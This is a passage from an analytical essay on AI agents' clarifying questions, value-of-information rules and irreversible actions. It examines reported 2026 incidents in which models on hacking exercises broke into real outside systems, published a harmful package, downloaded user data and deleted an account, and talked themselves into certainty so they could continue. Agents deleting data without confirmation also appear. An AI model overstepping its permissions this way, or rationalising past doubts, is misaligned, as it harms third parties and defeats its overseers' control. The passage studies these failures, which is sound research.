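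Tang and colleagues judge plans by the true facts, not by what the agent could have known. An agent that asked every sensible question but missed one fact gets the same mark as an agent that asked nothing, if neither plan can be carried out. Their measure of needless asking is also partly objective, because in most tasks the solver compares the records only with the true fact. Before asking, the agent can't know that vehicle 2's deadline has moved to 10:40 rather than to an earlier time that would upset the plan. So a question about vehicle 2 may have been worth asking on the agent's evidence, just as looking up a patient's allergies can be worthwhile even if she has none.

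The operator also refuses to answer general questions such as "any other constraints?", which makes it harder to get information than it would be from a colleague. But tests with simulated users can also be too easy. When 19 people played the operator in 79 sessions, 43 per cent of their replies to a wrong plan left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7 per cent for an ordinary simulated user. An agent that acts first and waits for someone to correct it may therefore look better in a simulation than it would with real people, although in this study its final plans failed about equally often with people and with simulated users.

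### A rule compared with the model's own judgement

Since models ask about the wrong things, one remedy is to make them estimate the value of each question. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives a procedure for this. The model lists what the user might want, assigns each possibility a probability, and simulates answers to several possible questions. It asks the best one only if the improvement the answer should bring to its later choice would outweigh the burden of asking. This procedure applies the formula for the value of information, using the model's own probabilities.

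They compared the rule with several alternatives on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. One was simply to tell the model to ask when it needed to. Others were to ask a fixed number of questions, or to ask until the model's confidence reached a set level. In one test, the model had to identify either an animal, for 1 point, or a patient's illness, for 10. Its score was the points for right answers minus the cost of its questions, so the researchers judged success by outcome. For Gemini 2.5 Flash the results were:

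| Cost of each question | Value-of-information rule | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 |

The comparison favours the alternatives, because the researchers tried several settings for them and kept the best at each cost. Telling the model to ask when needed, which is closest to its unaided choice, did worse than the more structured methods. When a question cost 0.20, however, the best policy was to ask nothing, and the rule lost 0.96. With accurate probabilities, the rule would on average do at least as well as not asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the models' confidence was less reliable for illnesses than for animals.

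Simulated household cooking tasks gave a similar result. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) gave each user unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk, and measured the share that the agent satisfied. With their value-of-information rule and some examples of other users' preferences, Llama 3.1 70B satisfied 56 to 59 per cent. A version that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. Without the examples, an agent using the rule did about as well as one that always asked, with one eleventh of the questions.

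The rule also adapted when a user could correct a mistake afterwards. In a test with ambiguous questions, it asked less and relied on corrections, because acting was then an easy way to learn. The other methods didn't adjust. When GPT-5.4-mini chose for itself, it asked very few questions once the researchers set its reasoning effort above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues think it used the extra reasoning to improve its answer, not to consider whether it needed more information.

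Not every version of the rule works. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) describes an adaptation of Dong's method that asks a question if the answer should make the model sufficiently more confident in its leading interpretation. Among the questions this adaptation approved, its value estimates had a rank correlation of 0.00 with a separate judge's ratings. Agents using it also earned 4.5 points less reward than agents with a fixed budget of interruptions, although they asked about as often. But this adaptation measures confidence, not the value of information. Jill's 90 per cent test, for example, would raise her confidence without changing her choice.

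Training may work better than prompting or explicit estimates. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask questions that are relevant to a software task and that the user can answer. The model matched GPT-5 on incomplete requests, with both scoring about 37 per cent, but it asked an average of 3.0 questions compared with GPT-5's 5.1.

### Acts that an agent can't undo

Asking a needless question does little harm compared with deleting the wrong data. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues cite a 2025 Business Insider report that an AI agent from the company Replit wiped a firm's code base in a test run. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes a test in which the instructions went from archiving one file to permanently deleting everything in a documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash carried them out without asking for confirmation and reported success. This counted as a failure because the model could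 have known from the sudden change of scale that the instruction might be a mistake. It would have failed even if the user had wanted the folder emptied.

*No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) instead measures damage regardless of what the agent had reason to think. A program compares the state of a database after each run with a list of permitted changes, and any other change counts as damage. Across nine models and 2,128 runs, every family of models did some damage. More capable models did damage on fewer tasks, with the share falling from seven in twenty to one in twenty. No task went wrong on every run.

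An agent that destroys data on half of its runs will pass a single test half of the time, like the doctor who guesses and happens to pick the cure. Repeating the test exposes this kind of luck. But each run starts from the same database, so repetition doesn't expose an agent that always takes the same gamble if that gamble succeeds on that database. To catch that agent, a tester also has to vary the facts the agent can't see.

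### Models that took real systems for a simulation

The incidents that Anthropic disclosed in 2026 involved real harm. The company had been testing models on hacking exercises that involved retrieving a secret from a fictional organisation's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, and they entered outsiders' systems.

On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents, found in a review of 141,006 test runs, in which models had attacked real targets. It thought they had done so because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and withdrew that explanation, because the company now thought it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Anthropic found biased reasoning,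 in which a model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered one company's database. It generally described its surroundings as simulated throughout. The researchers later showed fresh copies of the same model individual pieces of the evidence it had seen, and the copies judged that 79 per cent of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted about 1 per cent of them as real. It never systematically tested whether its surroundings were real, and Anthropic called its assessment of the situation negligent.

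An unreleased research model ran tests when its assigned target disappeared. After long deliberation, it concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. Copies of the model that saw the evidence piece by piece took 66 per cent of it as a sign that the environment was real, compared with 31 per cent for the original model. The original model broke into an outside system, then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When the researchers replayed that moment, the model stopped only 5.5 per cent of the time.

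Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that the exercise covered it, because its name was almost the same as the fictional company's and its system was reachable. The model downloaded users' data and deleted an account. When the researchers replayed key moments, it questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5 per cent of cases.

An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its exercise after accidentally making the target unreachable. The command to stop didn't work, and the model went on to enter a third party's system without questioning whether it had permission.

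### Three verdicts on the same conduct

Suppose, as in the folder example, that finishing the exercise is worth 5 if everything is simulated, breaking into a real organisation is worth −1,000, stopping is worth 0, and a reliable test of whether the systems are real subtracts 1 from the total. If *p* is the probability that they are real, proceeding without testing has an expected value of 5(1 − *p*) − 1,000*p*.

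On the objective view, all four break-ins were wrong because the systems were real, and they would have been wrong even if the evidence for a simulation had been overwhelming. But the failure to test was not wrong on this view, since the models ought to have stopped without testing. An objectivist can still call the failure blameworthy, as Graham would.

He could also try to derive a duty to test from what a test would have led Mythos 5 to do, but the replays make this difficult. At one important moment, stronger signs that the situation was real raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that its target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unmistakable statement that it had reached the public internet made it give up its original route, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of replays.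 On this account, Mythos 5 had a duty to test only if the test would have given an unmistakable answer. Its recklessness would have excused it from running most tests, because they would not have changed what it did.

On the belief-relative view, whether the model acted permissibly depends on what it believed. In one replay, researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 per cent. On the figures above, that gives proceeding an expected value of about −45. When the researchers asked why it was proceeding, it lowered the estimate to 1 or 2 per cent or less. At 1 per cent, the expected value was still about −5, but below about half a per cent, proceeding would have been better than stopping. Among the replays in which the model admitted some possibility of harm and the researchers pressed it, it retreated to certainty in 56 per cent and stopped or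 reduced its activity in only 7 per cent. If duty depends on the model's actual confidence, the model could make the break-in permissible by talking itself into certainty, much as the doctor in the earlier example gained confidence from a swig of coffee.

These answers may not report beliefs at all. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27 per cent of its answers when the researchers described the question as private, and in 13 per cent otherwise. Tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak signs of doubts that it didn't express. Anthropic says its own researchers disagreed about such questions, including what it means for a model to hold a belief. Opus 4.7's answers are at least easier to use. On average, it estimated a 25 per cent probability that its target was a real company unconnected with the exercise, so proceeding was worth about −246 by its own estimate.

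On the evidence-relative view, what Mythos 5 ought to have done depends on how likely the evidence made it that the systems were real. The figure of 79 per cent isn't that probability, because the fresh copies saw each piece of evidence without the instruction that there was no internet access. That instruction was also evidence, as was the fact that many of the settings in which Anthropic trains its models are simulations. But proceeding was the worst of the three options at any probability above about half a per cent, and it is hard to read the evidence as supporting a lower one. As with the folder, testing was best up to 80 per cent, and above that Mythos 5 ought to have stopped without testing.

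### Whether the models could have checked

The research model tested whether its surroundings were real, but when the researchers replayed its deliberation, it reached the wrong conclusion 75 per cent of the time. If a model reads tests this badly and *p* is 5 per cent, testing and then acting on its conclusion is worth at most 0.95 × 5 − 0.05 × 0.75 × 1,000 − 1, or about −34, so it ought to stop instead. Neth makes the same point about people who would misuse information, with a supposed error rate rather than a measured one. A fresh copy of the model might have judged the results better, since copies without the history of the task read the same evidence more accurately.

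Opus 4.7 had no one to ask, because the runs went on for hours without anyone replying, and its instructions didn't list which systems it could attack. It could have checked only by asking itself who had given it permission. When the researchers asked whether it had permission, it said yes in 75 per cent of replays. When they then asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company's live system, it admitted every time that it had none. So it could have found the answer by thinking a moment longer, and on the evidence-relative view it can be faulted for not doing so. On a belief-relative view, it is harder to fault a model for not asking a question that never occurred to it.

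The models could stop whether or not they could check. In another replay, the researchers told the research model that it could end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment made the task impossible. Every time, it gave up within four turns of finding that its target was gone. The early Opus 4.6 had tried to stop, but even after the command failed, it could have stayed out of anyone else's system.

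Anthropic found no single cause for the behaviour, but training on tasks designed to teach boundaries did reduce biased reasoning. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the right response was to accept failure. Anthropic regrets removing early versions of these tasks from Mythos 5's training. It also trained the released version with a penalty for unnecessary clarifying questions, though it doesn't blame that penalty for the incidents. Even so, a developer who penalises needless questions without equally penalising failures to ask necessary ones will teach a model to check too little.

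### What this evidence can't decide

Anthropic also recreated the hacking exercise in a simulation, where no outsider could be harmed. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. In the flagged runs that Anthropic reviewed, the models had in some way treated the situation as fake, which it was. On the objective view, they did nothing wrong to outsiders in these runs, and the results matter only as a sign of what they might do elsewhere. On the evidence-relative view, a model acted wrongly if its evidence left a real chance that the systems were genuine. Anthropic takes a similar view, finding the conduct less worrying where the simulation was recognisable as one.

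Objective and prospective consequentialists can both accept every figure from these runs. Researchers can use replays to find which clues change a model's behavior, and repeated tests to measure how often it asks a useful question or destroys data. Those frequencies don't settle whether a harmless run was wrong, because that depends on whether wrongness is determined by outcomes or by prospects. The success of value-of-information rules doesn't settle this either, since an objectivist can also welcome the better results that agents often get by following them.
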